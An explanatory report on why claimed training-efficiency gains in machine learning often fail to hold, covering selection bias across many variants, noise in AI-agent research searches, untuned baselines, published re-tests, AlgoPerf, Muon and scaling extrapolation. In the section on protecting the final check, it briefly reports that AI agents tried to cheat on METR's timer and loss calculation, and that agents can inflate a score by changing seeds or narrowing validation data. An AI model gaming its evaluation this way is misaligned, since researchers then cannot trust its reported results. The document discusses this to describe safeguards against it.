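Running each idea eight times did not protect the agents from false gains, because they tried so many ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few settings. If all 650 had been useless and independent, and the agent had run each one eight times, the best would still have seemed about 0.9% faster. METR's 40 reruns of each solution make such false gains much smaller. METR plotted the best rerun solution at each level of spending, so some selection remained, but the best of 60 equally good solutions would look only about 0.3% faster than the average one.

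METR also compared the agents with people on the same budget. An agent's expenditure horizon is the spending level at which its gain equals what human contributors would be expected to achieve for the same money. Beyond that level, people would be better value. From interviews with two contributors and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, and between $600 and $3,300 for the other four models. Opus 4.8 had the longest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. At METR's rate, people would have achieved Opus 4.8's final 1.5% for about $3,750.

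The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If 1% costs $1,000, the horizons shrink to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. If it costs $10,000, they grow to $14,400 and $9,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, since one contributor put about 500 hours into thinking and discussion that he didn't assign to any particular record.

A real gain may still not be worth adopting. METR asked the contest's maintainer to judge the main changes that the two best models made:

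| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share of steps on long passages | 0.6–0.8% | Good |
| Opus 4.8 | Less attention computation in the longest stage | about 0.6% | Mergeable, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Training past the end of the schedule until the model reaches the target | 0.55% | Rejected as brittle |
| Opus 4.8 | Different attention window in the extension stage | 0.1% | Mergeable, less general |
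| Opus 4.8 | Fix for memory crashes | about 0% | Rejected, no impact |
| GPT-5.5 | Averaging the output layer's weights for the final loss check | 0.5% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing large parts of the network when the loss is close to the target | 0.5% | Rejected as brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training text | 0.4% | Good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freezing some small parameters for the last 40 steps | 0.1–0.2% | Mergeable, less general |
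| GPT-5.5 | More steps at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Mergeable, less general |

The maintainer would merge about 70% of the changes, but those account for only about 60% of the speed-up for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Counting only the changes he would merge, the gains are roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. He called GPT-5.5's data loader, which the agent found by examining how long each training step took, the "coolest one". He described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. The rejected changes that he called brittle depend on the exact loss target of 3.28, so they help win this contest but don't improve training in general.

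The gains in the table come from the agents' intermediate scores. They add up to about 1.9% for Opus 4.8 and 1.6% for GPT-5.5, both higher than METR measured in its reruns. Luck in the intermediate scores would explain the difference, but so would overlapping changes, such as two ways of saving the same steps.

METR started agents from record 78 because, in an earlier attempt that started from record 12, set in 2024, some agents applied improvements they knew from later records. None of the models showed knowledge of records after 78. But the code for record 78 already contained contributions from AI agents, so some of the improvements that agents find easily had probably been made already. In an earlier note, METR examined four records credited partly to agents and judged that all four were real improvements but none was deep.

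METR ran each model only once, on one problem, and doesn't know whether OpenAI or Anthropic train their models on the speedrun. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted many of those experiments. It expects a better setup to make the gains cheaper, but not much larger. The agents also worked alone, and people working with agents may do better.

Prime Intellect compared models on the speedrun with more repeats, but it also introduced some selection. Because it found improvements hard to tell from seed noise, it started at least three runs for most models, then continued the best one if it looked promising after 24 hours. When three runs differ only by noise, the best is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The newer models Claude Fable and Claude Opus 5 led the comparison whether Prime Intellect limited time, experiments or output,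 so METR's figures for Opus 4.8 are probably out of date.

### Evaluation noise in long searches

If luck accumulates during a search, searching for longer may not help and could even make the final result worse. In earlier studies of agents in machine-learning competitions, results peaked within a day and then declined. Researchers blamed overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted their solutions to the particular validation data.

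Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues tested that explanation at Meta in *AIRA2* (2026). Their system runs eight agents in parallel, each with its own processor, on 30 past competitions from the website Kaggle. The system keeps a population of solutions ranked by score, and the agents modify the best ones. The main measure is percentile rank, the share of human competitors that the final solution would have beaten.

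In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. In the other, the system split the labelled data once, before the search began. Agents trained on 80% of it. The system scored every solution on a hidden 10% to guide the search, and used another hidden 10% only to choose the final solution. With self-reported scores, the average percentile rank was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With the hidden data, it was 71.8 and 76.0. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, based on three runs per competition, so the difference is clear. The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than its table implies.

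Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noise rather than overfitting. When each solution is scored on a different split of the data, one with an easy split can outrank better solutions, and the search then builds on it. Bugs have the same effect. In one case, a faulty evaluation gave a perfect score regardless of the data, so no later solution could beat it and the search stopped making progress.

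Results on the real test kept improving even with a fixed division of the data. If the agents had been overfitting to the hidden search data, those results would have declined. It also made little difference whether the system chose the final solution with the search data or with the untouched 10%. This is good evidence that overfitting was small in searches of this length, though the paper warns that it could become a problem when agents have more compute. The experiment changed the fixed division, the hidden labels and the outside scoring together, so it can't show which part of the new procedure helped most.

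The system would still have done about 4 percentile points better if it had chosen its final solution using the real test scores. In an earlier agent system, choosing this way would have increased the share of competitions where the agent won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points.

### Protecting the final check

The simplest remedy is to rerun the winner with fresh seeds. The new runs played no part in the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the winner's quality, however many variants the researcher tried. For the speedrun, 40 reruns take about 8 GPU-hours of training and are enough to reliably detect a gain of about 0.5%. Confirming a gain of 0.1% would take about 1,000 runs of each version. If she reruns several finalists and reports the best, selecting again introduces some bias, but it is small when each finalist has many runs.

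Fresh test data serves the same purpose when the score depends on a set of questions, because rerunning a solution on the questions used to select it won't show whether those questions happened to suit it. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting and final versions on questions that the search never used. In their loops, 64 such questions added about a tenth to the cost and removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many of the gains. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* argues for the same separation in all automated research, where one score would guide the search and protected evidence would decide what counts as a discovery.

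Separate data doesn't help if agents can change how it is used. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes a system for research on four-legged robots, notes that agents working towards a single score can raise it by changing seeds or narrowing the validation data. The system's developers therefore made agents record a prediction and an outcome for every experiment on a card that nobody can edit afterwards. METR similarly put the timer and the loss calculation in files that its agents could not change, after agents had tried to cheat on earlier versions.

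If a laboratory has to reuse the same test data many times, it can limit what the agent learns from each use. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, propose REUSE, which shows the agent only whether the system accepted or rejected its change, never the scores. The test data can then influence later proposals only through the list of past decisions. REUSE divides a total error rate, such as 5%, among all the lists that could have occurred, so that the chance of accepting even one false improvement in the whole run stays below 5%.

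The p-value threshold tightens quickly. With eight variants per round, each variant in the first round has to pass at about p < 0.0016. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the threshold is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. But the gain needed to pass grows much more slowly. If the old and new versions disagree on 10% of 10,000 test questions, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 1.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

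Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task of predicting types of forest cover, with 200 rounds per search and 30 searches per method. A loop that accepted the best of up to eight variants whenever it beat the current version on 2,000 test examples accepted 13 changes per search, 19% of which were false. REUSE accepted about three per search, and none were false. Both methods ended with the same true improvement, about 7 percentage points. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons also prevented false acceptances, but it improved the system by only 2.35 points because it was too strict in the early rounds, when real gains were easiest to find.

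The equal final result suggests that false changes did little harm in this task, presumably because most were close to neutral. Hu and Tang likewise found that stricter acceptance rules did not improve their loops' final accuracy. A lab may therefore tolerate some useless changes if it only wants a better model, but it has more reason to worry if it wants to know which changes worked so that it can use them elsewhere or decide what to try next.

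A search also needs a rule for when to stop. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that accepted a change only if it helped on held-out questions. In one run, the loop made several real improvements, then kept accepting changes after the gains had run out. The last two changes were indistinguishable from chance, and the final system was only 0.01 better than the starting one. *Regimes* suggests stopping when successive changes no longer help by more than the noise.

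Finally, the researcher can remove changes from a successful stack one at a time and discard those that make no difference, as Prime Intellect did with its agents' speedrun results. For a stack of 20 changes, with 16 runs for each removal and 16 for the full stack, this takes 336 runs, or about 64 GPU-hours at the size of the speedrun. If each run took 1,000 GPU-hours, the same check would use about 12% of the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

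## Weak baselines and gains that hold on only one benchmark

New seeds and new test questions remove luck from a result, but they can't fix an unfair or narrow comparison. Suppose a researcher spends a week finding good settings for her new method and runs the old one with its default settings. The old method may lose in every repeat, even if the whole gain comes from the tuning. Or suppose the new method helps only in one program, on one data set, at one model size or for one target score. It will win every time she tests it there, even if it loses everywhere else.

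### How tuning can look like a gain

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, measured how much tuning matters for AdamW, long the usual optimizer for language models, and Muon, an optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. They tried 23 combinations of settings per optimizer on each of four tasks, two with small language models and two with small image classifiers. With one combination picked at random, AdamW's average loss over training was 7.5% higher than with the best of the 23. With the best of five random picks the gap was 0.4%, and with the best of ten it was 0.1%.

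A researcher could therefore compare a well-tuned copy of AdamW with one running on a random setting and find a "gain" of about 7%. On the same measure, Muon beat a well-tuned AdamW by only 3.3% and 4.5% on the two language tasks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 7% figure comes from shorter runs and also covers images. Even so, the false gain is larger than Muon's real gains, and it would still appear if the researcher repeated the comparison a hundred times.

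Unequal tuning can also hide a real gain. Muon was more sensitive to its settings, with a gap of 13.7% for one randomly chosen setting and 1.7% for the best of five, so a quick test with one untuned setting for each optimizer would tend to underestimate it.

### Re-tests of published methods

Several teams have retested published improvements under common rules. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt about 50 Transformer variants in the codebase of T5, a Google language model. They kept the training settings fixed and, with a few exceptions, matched each variant to the 223-million-parameter baseline in size or number of operations. They trained each one on web text, then on three further language tasks, and separately on English-to-German translation.

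Only 15 of the variants finished the main training with a lower loss than the baseline. Most of those that helped noticeably fell into one of three groups: small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer); variants that had more parameters or ran slower; and variants that came from the codebase used for the tests. To check their code for mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review it. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct.

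The fixed settings suited the baseline, so this design was biased against the new variants, the reverse of the usual bias. Narang and colleagues checked how much this mattered for one variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The best of 25 configurations cut its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, closing about 60% of the gap to the baseline's 2.182. They argue that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if poor tuning fully explained the variants' weak results, more of them would have happened to do well with the settings they got. That is reasonable for someone who wants a drop-in improvement, but a company willing to retune its whole recipe might have got more out of some of the rejected ideas. Two of the small changes that did well in 2021, the SwiGLU activation and RMS normalization, are now standard in models such as Llama and Qwen.

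Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020), in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, compared 15 popular optimizers on eight problems and tuned every one. They used four learning-rate schedules and tuning budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 trials, for a total of 53,760 runs. No optimizer was clearly best, and none of the newer ones consistently beat Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Trying several optimizers with their default settings worked about as well as tuning a single one. Rankings changed from problem to problem, so someone who tests a new optimizer on two or three problems can easily pick ones where it happens to lead. The longest of the eight problems took under six hours on one old graphics processor, so the study is weak evidence about large language models.

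Comparisons can also be unfair because of when the researcher measures the score. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards zero by the end of a run, and models tend to reach their best score only then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old and a new method both train for 100,000 steps and reach the same final score, but the old one takes 12 hours and the new one 8. If the researcher compares them at 8 hours, the old method has finished only two-thirds of its steps and its learning rate is still high, so it looks much worse. If its schedule had been shortened to end at 8 hours, the old method might have done just as well.

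In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) re-tested six "efficient training" methods and found comparisons of this kind in the original papers for four of them. They gave each method the same 6, 12 or 24 hours on a reference machine, tuned its settings, and made the learning rate reach its minimum when the time ran out. With 24 hours, none of the six improved the model's performance on later tasks. One method, layer stacking, trains a shallow network and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. On a T5 model it scored 38.9 against the baseline's 34.2 after 6 hours, but after 24 hours the baseline led by 39.5 to 38.9, so the gain in short runs would have misled anyone planning a long one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and colleagues (2026) report the same problem with newer optimizers, whose ranking can flip partway through training as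 the learning rate falls.

The newest re-test suggests that little has changed. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent tested 19 newer changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They used the same recipe for every change and scored each model by its average over 12 benchmarks. Three baseline runs with different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice that, but only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant after the team divided the 5% significance threshold among the 19 tests. The better of the two gained 0.9 points.

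Even those two improvements may not both be real. Three runs are very few for estimating noise, and a test that allows for this gave Softpick a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, that is 0.10, above the usual limit. HybridNorm failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. Seven other promising changes, including Softpick, beat the baseline at that size by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking had little to do with their ranking in the smaller model. The team ran the larger baseline only once, so part of all seven gains could come from an unusually low score in that run.

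In the same study, replacing one step of the attention mechanism with a sigmoid function raised the validation loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. A researcher who looked only at loss would have thought the change nearly harmless.

### The AlgoPerf competition

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), a working group of the industry body MLCommons argued that progress on training algorithms had stalled because nobody had a convincing way to compare them. The group created AlgoPerf, a competition that includes tuning in the score. Contestants may change only the training algorithm. The organizers run each entry on identical machines with eight graphics processors and measure how long it takes to reach a set validation score on each of eight tasks, including image recognition, speech recognition, translation and predicting clicks on advertisements.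 An entry that misses the target in the time allowed gets an infinite time for that task.

There are two sets of tuning rules. Under external tuning, a contestant submits a range of settings that must be the same for every task. The organizers draw five combinations from it and keep the fastest time, repeat this with five different seeds, and take the median. Under self-tuning, the algorithm has no settings for anyone to adjust, and any time it spends tuning itself counts as training time. To discourage entries that fit only the published tasks, the organizers also tested entries on six variants of those tasks that contestants hadn't seen.

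*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 18 entries by 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, training about 28% faster than the tuned baseline on average. Under self-tuning, the winner was a version of AdamW without a fixed learning-rate schedule, which beat its baseline by about 8% and was the only entry to do so. These gains were tested much more strictly than most published ones.

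The results still varied widely across tasks. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry. No entry reached the target on every task. When the organizers recalculated the ranking with one task left out at a time, the winners stayed the same in all but one case. A smaller set of tasks, meant as a qualifying round using less compute, identified weak entries but changed the ranking substantially. So a few tasks may be enough to reject a bad idea, but choosing the best of several good ones takes more tasks.

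### Muon, a small-benchmark gain that transferred

Muon is the best-known case of an improvement that began on a small benchmark and worked elsewhere. AdamW scales each parameter's step separately, using that parameter's own recent history. Muon treats each weight matrix as a unit. It takes a running average M of the matrix's gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the loss. Any such matrix can be written as

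M = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the size of the change along each one. Muon moves the weights along approximately U Vᵀ, so a few dominant directions no longer drown out the rest. Distributed Shampoo also works with whole matrices, and Wen and colleagues found that all the fastest optimizers in their comparison did so. Nothing about the idea depends on the speedrun's loss target, unlike the brittle changes that METR's agents found.

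*MuonAll* (2025) reports that Muon first did well on small language models but had to be modified before it could train large ones. Developers have used it for Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and, according to the chipmaker Nvidia, GLM-5. *MuLoCo* tested Muon in a method for training across many loosely connected machines. Muon did better than AdamW at every model size, and at 15 billion parameters the system performed about as well as strong conventional training.

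However, a team's adoption of a method isn't always independent confirmation that the method is better. In *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a team building Portuguese language models chose Muon after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens. The team based its choice on how steady the gradients were during training, which is only an indirect sign of a better model.

Estimates of Muon's gain over AdamW differ widely. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* reports that Muon reached a target loss with 48% to 52% of the training that AdamW needed, a gain of about 2x. Wen and colleagues put the gain of Muon-like optimizers at 1.4x for models with 100 million parameters and 1.1x for models with 1.2 billion. Differences in how well each team tuned AdamW may explain part of the gap.

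Which optimizer wins can also depend on whether the two are given equal data or equal training time. When Akhtar and colleagues gave Muon and AdamW the same amount of data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With the same training time, Muon still led by about 20% on images, but AdamW led by 3% to 7% on language. The optimizer took up 56% to 70% of training time with the version of Muon they used, compared with 6% to 9% with AdamW, so the Muon runs processed less than half as much data per hour.

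That result probably doesn't apply to large models. Muon's extra work per update depends on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the number of tokens in the batch. Akhtar and colleagues used about 4,000 tokens per update in their language tasks, while the Tencent runs used about a million, so Muon's extra work would be a much smaller share of the total there. Akhtar and colleagues also cite a test with an 8-billion-parameter model in which the slowdown was much smaller.

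Muon's lead may not extend to every later use of a model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared carefully tuned models of 30 to 600 million parameters and found that which optimizer's models did better in fine-tuning depended on the amount of pretraining data. Muon is also a single success that people remember because it worked, so we can't infer from it how often gains on small benchmarks transfer.

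### An automated search against a slow baseline

AI agents often report their gains over a baseline that someone else chose. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed ideas in batches, other software turned the ideas into code and ran them, and the results guided the next batch. On the pretraining task, the models tried to lower the loss of a 124-million-parameter network in runs of 25 minutes each. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the best recipe. Si and colleagues then ran it on eight H100 processors, the hardware used in the NanoGPT speedrun, and it reached the speedrun's target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 minutes for the baseline.

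The result is a 1.8x gain over the baseline. But the best human entry in the speedrun in December 2025 took 2.1 minutes to train a model of the same size to the same loss on the same type and number of processors. The search didn't optimize for time to the target, so the comparison somewhat understates what the search could have achieved, but its recipe still took more than nine times as long as the best known one. The result shows that the agents can usefully improve a slow program, but not that they found anything that would help someone who already trains models well.

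Tuning alone achieved most of the gain. Si and colleagues had an AI model sort the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new code. The baseline's loss was 3.255. Opus's best idea with new code reached 3.141, and its best idea that only changed settings reached 3.147, about 95% of that improvement. The model may have sorted some ideas incorrectly, but the small difference suggests that a properly tuned baseline would have removed most of the apparent gain.

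The pattern was similar in post-training, where the task was to improve a small model's mathematical reasoning. The search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student in a Stanford course reached on the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler reinforcement-learning rule beat GRPO, the standard method used as the baseline, and then tuned the settings precisely. The 69.4% is the highest accuracy that any of hundreds of ideas reached at any point in training, on the same questions that guided the search, so some of the gain is probably luck.

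Si and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the winning ideas work at a larger scale or on other data. They also noticed that several ideas closely resembled recently published papers. Prime Intellect similarly found that its agents on the speedrun's optimizer track could not propose genuinely new ideas when required to. Recombining known methods can produce a large gain over an old baseline but no gain over a current one.

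### The steps and cost of a fair comparison

The re-tests suggest a procedure that would catch most of these errors:

1. Before running anything, the researcher writes down the tasks, the score and the compute budget. She includes tasks other than the one that suggested the idea, and if possible a second codebase. If the gain is supposed to beat current practice, the baseline has to be the best current method.
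2. She gives the old and new methods the same number of tuning trials. Equal numbers aren't enough if one method's range of settings is badly chosen, so if the best setting lies at the edge of the range, she widens it.
3. She ends every run at the same budget, with the learning-rate schedule fitted to that budget, and compares the methods only at the end.
4. She reruns the chosen settings of both methods with fresh seeds.
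5. She opens the test data once, after fixing everything else, and reports each task separately as well as the average.

Twenty tuning trials and 5 fresh seeds on each of three tasks come to 75 runs per method, or 150 for both. At the speedrun's scale, 150 runs take about 29 GPU-hours. A run of the Tencent team's 1.2-billion-parameter model takes eight processors about 16 hours, so 150 runs would take about 19,000 processor-hours. That is under 1% of the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final training run, but a laboratory couldn't use that much compute on every idea its agents propose.

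Akhtar and colleagues tuned with runs a fifth of the full length, which would cut the 150 runs to the equivalent of 54 full-length runs, at the risk of choosing settings that suit only short runs. A laboratory that tests many ideas can also nearly halve the compute per idea by tuning its baseline once and reusing the results. It has to tune again whenever it adopts an improvement, because the improved method becomes the new baseline.

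AlgoPerf shows how much compute and human effort a more thorough version takes. Each entry under external tuning needed 350 runs and about 3,500 hours on an eight-processor machine, and the whole competition took about 49,000 hours on such machines. Kasimbeg and colleagues propose using three seeds instead of five, which would save 40% of the compute. They also propose replacing the six hidden variants with one or two additional tasks, because designing the variants took so much human effort.

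The organizers also had to keep differences in software from distorting the comparison between algorithms. Contestants could use either PyTorch or JAX, software frameworks with different default settings for the same operations. Until the organizers rewrote the tasks to use newer PyTorch features, the two frameworks differed in speed by up to 60%, more than twice the winning optimizer's 28% gain.

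## Whether a gain seen in a small model holds in a large one

A fair comparison, repeated with new random seeds on several tasks, shows which method is better at the model size tested. A company needs to know which is better at the size it will release, and training that model may take a million times more compute than the test. A gain can grow, shrink or turn into a loss as models get larger.

### How a gain changes with compute

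Loss falls as developers use more compute, but it can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Call the lowest possible loss the floor, E. The distance between a model's loss and the floor shrinks roughly as a power of the training compute C. For an old method and a new one, that means

L_old − E = A × C^(−a)

L_new − E = B × C^(−b)

A and B are constants, and the exponents a and b say how fast each method improves as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal, with C as the new method's compute, gives the compute-equivalent gain:

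C_old = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

gain = C_old / C = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every size, so one test at any size can measure it. The gain grows with compute if b is larger than a and shrinks if b is smaller. The table compares two hypothetical methods, one that needs twice the old method's compute in a small test and one that needs half.

| Compute, relative to the small test | Gain if b/a = 1.2 | Gain if b/a = 0.8 |
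|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.5x | 2x |
| 10x | 0.8x | 1.3x |
| 32x | 1x | 1x |
| 1,000x | 2x | 0.5x |
| 100,000x | 5x | 0.2x |

With b/a at 1.2, the gain rises by a factor of 10^0.2, about 1.6, for every tenfold increase in compute. The method breaks even after one and a half orders of magnitude and gives a 5x gain after five. A researcher who ran only the small test would have rejected it and adopted the other method, which ends up needing five times as much compute as the one it replaced.

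More seeds wouldn't have changed the decision. Suppose the old method's exponent is 0.09 and its loss in the small test is 1.5 above the floor. The slow starter's loss would then be about 0.10 higher, nearly 70 times the random variation in the NanoGPT speedrun, so every repeat would correctly show that it is worse in a small model. The useful evidence is how this gap changes with scale. With ten times the compute, it shrinks to about 0.03.

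Some papers express the gain in terms of the old method's compute, which changes the exponent to 1 − a/b. In the example, the gain then grows about 1.5x for each tenfold increase in compute, instead of 1.6x. The underlying curves are the same, but comparing growth rates between papers requires knowing which method's compute each paper uses.

### The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

The best-measured case is the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, all on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate for each design at a range of sizes, then fitted power laws with a floor of 1.9. The final experiments took three days on eight older graphics processors.

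The Transformer's exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067, a ratio of about 1.4. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the compute used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a compute advantage of about 77x. Earlier estimates for roughly that scale were 60x and 20x to 50x, so this modest extrapolation was somewhat high but roughly right. All of these models were very weak. At a loss of 4.4, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 80.

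A small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the dropout settings that earlier work recommended and 5.9 with no dropout. If the fitted curve holds at that size, removing dropout lowered the loss as much as using about 8x more compute would have, which matches the Transformer's whole lead over the LSTM at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues turned dropout off, but they warn that better settings for LSTMs could still exist, since few researchers have studied how to scale them.

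They also undid improvements one at a time in a small modern Transformer. The SwiGLU activation function gave a 1.17x gain, rotary position encoding (which tells the model where each token sits) gave 1.44x, and the AdamW optimizer gave 1.67x over plain gradient descent. Moving normalization to before each layer gave 1.87x, and learning-rate schedules made less than 5% difference. All the measured changes together gave less than 10x.

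Most of the gains stayed about the same at every size. When the team undid four changes made since 2017, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. They treat that difference as negligible, and it is over the range they tested. But taken literally, it would make the combined gain grow about 1.1x per tenfold increase in compute, doubling over seven orders of magnitude. Experiments this small can't show whether that growth is real.

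The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from those four changes gives 3.55x, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33x on the fitted curves, or 2.7x when comparing individual training runs. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product was 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which runs worse than the engine alone would explain because the other parts no longer fit it. A laboratory that confirms ten changes separately and multiplies their gains will therefore overestimate the improvement in its next model.

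### From small experiments to 2023-sized models

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of historical models, that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for that figure by extending their curves to the compute of notable models in 2023, and reached a gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and dividing compute better between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7. Both gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The remaining factor of 2.6 comes mostly from mixture-of-experts models, for which the team used a published estimate.

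These numbers have changed between versions of the paper. The ICML 2026 abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gives an older figure, 6,930x, and the 6.3x and 26x that Epoch AI quoted for the Transformer also come from an earlier version.

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28x | 7.9x |
| The same at a loss of 4.4 | 26x | 29x |
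| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Share that depends on scale | 89% | 88% |

The total halved while the gains measured at small scale rose slightly, so the total depends heavily on the extrapolation. Epoch AI objected that the earlier version used runs of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP (under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs) to draw conclusions about 10²³, five orders of magnitude higher, and that the degree of scale dependence might itself change over that range. The paper's own sensitivity test supports this concern. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Holding the formula's constants fixed instead gives 17x to 2.16 million x, but that also changes the losses the team measured, so the first range is fairer. Most of the gain depended on scale in every variation they tried.

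A gain that grows with scale also makes progress look continuous when nobody has found anything new. In an earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built the same way, improves by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM and not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The stale baselines described in the previous section also create false progress, but here it gets larger every year as compute grows.

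### When small runs point the wrong way

The 3.7x gain came from correcting a mistake that small experiments had produced. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion. Later work traced Kaplan's error to using models that were too small, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers), and a warm-up phase of fixed length.

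Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule. It gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ | 10²² | 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1.5x | 1.1x | 1.0x | 1.2x | 1.8x | 3.4x | 7.3x |

The two rules cross near 10¹⁹ FLOP, so experiments around that size could hardly distinguish them. Below that size, the trend points in the wrong direction. Extending a straight line through the gains measured at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ would predict that the Chinchilla rule needs twice as much compute as Kaplan's at 10²³, but the formula gives a seventh as much. The table assumes that Chinchilla's fitted loss formula holds at every size, including sizes well below those used to fit it, and nobody knows how many developers followed Kaplan's advice. Still, it shows that extrapolating in a straight line from two small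 tests can be badly wrong if the real relationship is curved.

Even when the relationship is a straight line, extrapolating along it magnifies measurement errors. In the earlier example, suppose a researcher measures the gain at the small size and at ten times the compute, and each estimate is typically off by 10%. Errors that large are realistic, because tuning that leaves the loss 0.4% too high is enough to cause them, and five random settings left about that gap for AdamW. Her prediction of 5x at 100,000 times the compute then has a typical range of 2.7x to 9.2x. If her second test instead uses a hundred times the compute of the first, the range narrows to 3.8x to 6.6x. She would probably adopt the method either way, but a change she expected to give 1.2x would be much harder to judge from the same tests.

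Some failures don't appear on a loss curve until the run is large. The Tencent team's HybridNorm, for example, failed to train at 3 billion parameters. Small runs can also miss benefits. Several changes that saved almost no arithmetic in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, such as RMS normalization and newer learning-rate schedules, make training more stable, but this benefit doesn't show up in a small run that would have been stable anyway.

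### The XLab study

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab compared successive generations of the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek models and identified changes that kept recurring. They assumed that training data changed little from one generation to the next. They called a change compute-independent if its benefit appears at small scale and continues or accelerates as scale grows, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm until the developer uses a lot of compute.

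In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several changes on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent changes (layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention) gave a combined gain of 3.5x. The compute-dependent changes "at best did nothing" and at worst slightly hurt the model. Josephson estimated that compute-dependent changes, above all the Transformer, account for perhaps 99% of the gain from better methods so far.

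The experiments can't support so strong a conclusion. The team trained models at only one size, so they couldn't observe any gain growing with model size, and they sorted the changes partly by reading the literature. They measured only pretraining loss and kept the data fixed, as Josephson acknowledges. Part of the 3.5x also differs in kind from the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' study, because FlashAttention does the same arithmetic in less time, which saves processor hours but no FLOP.

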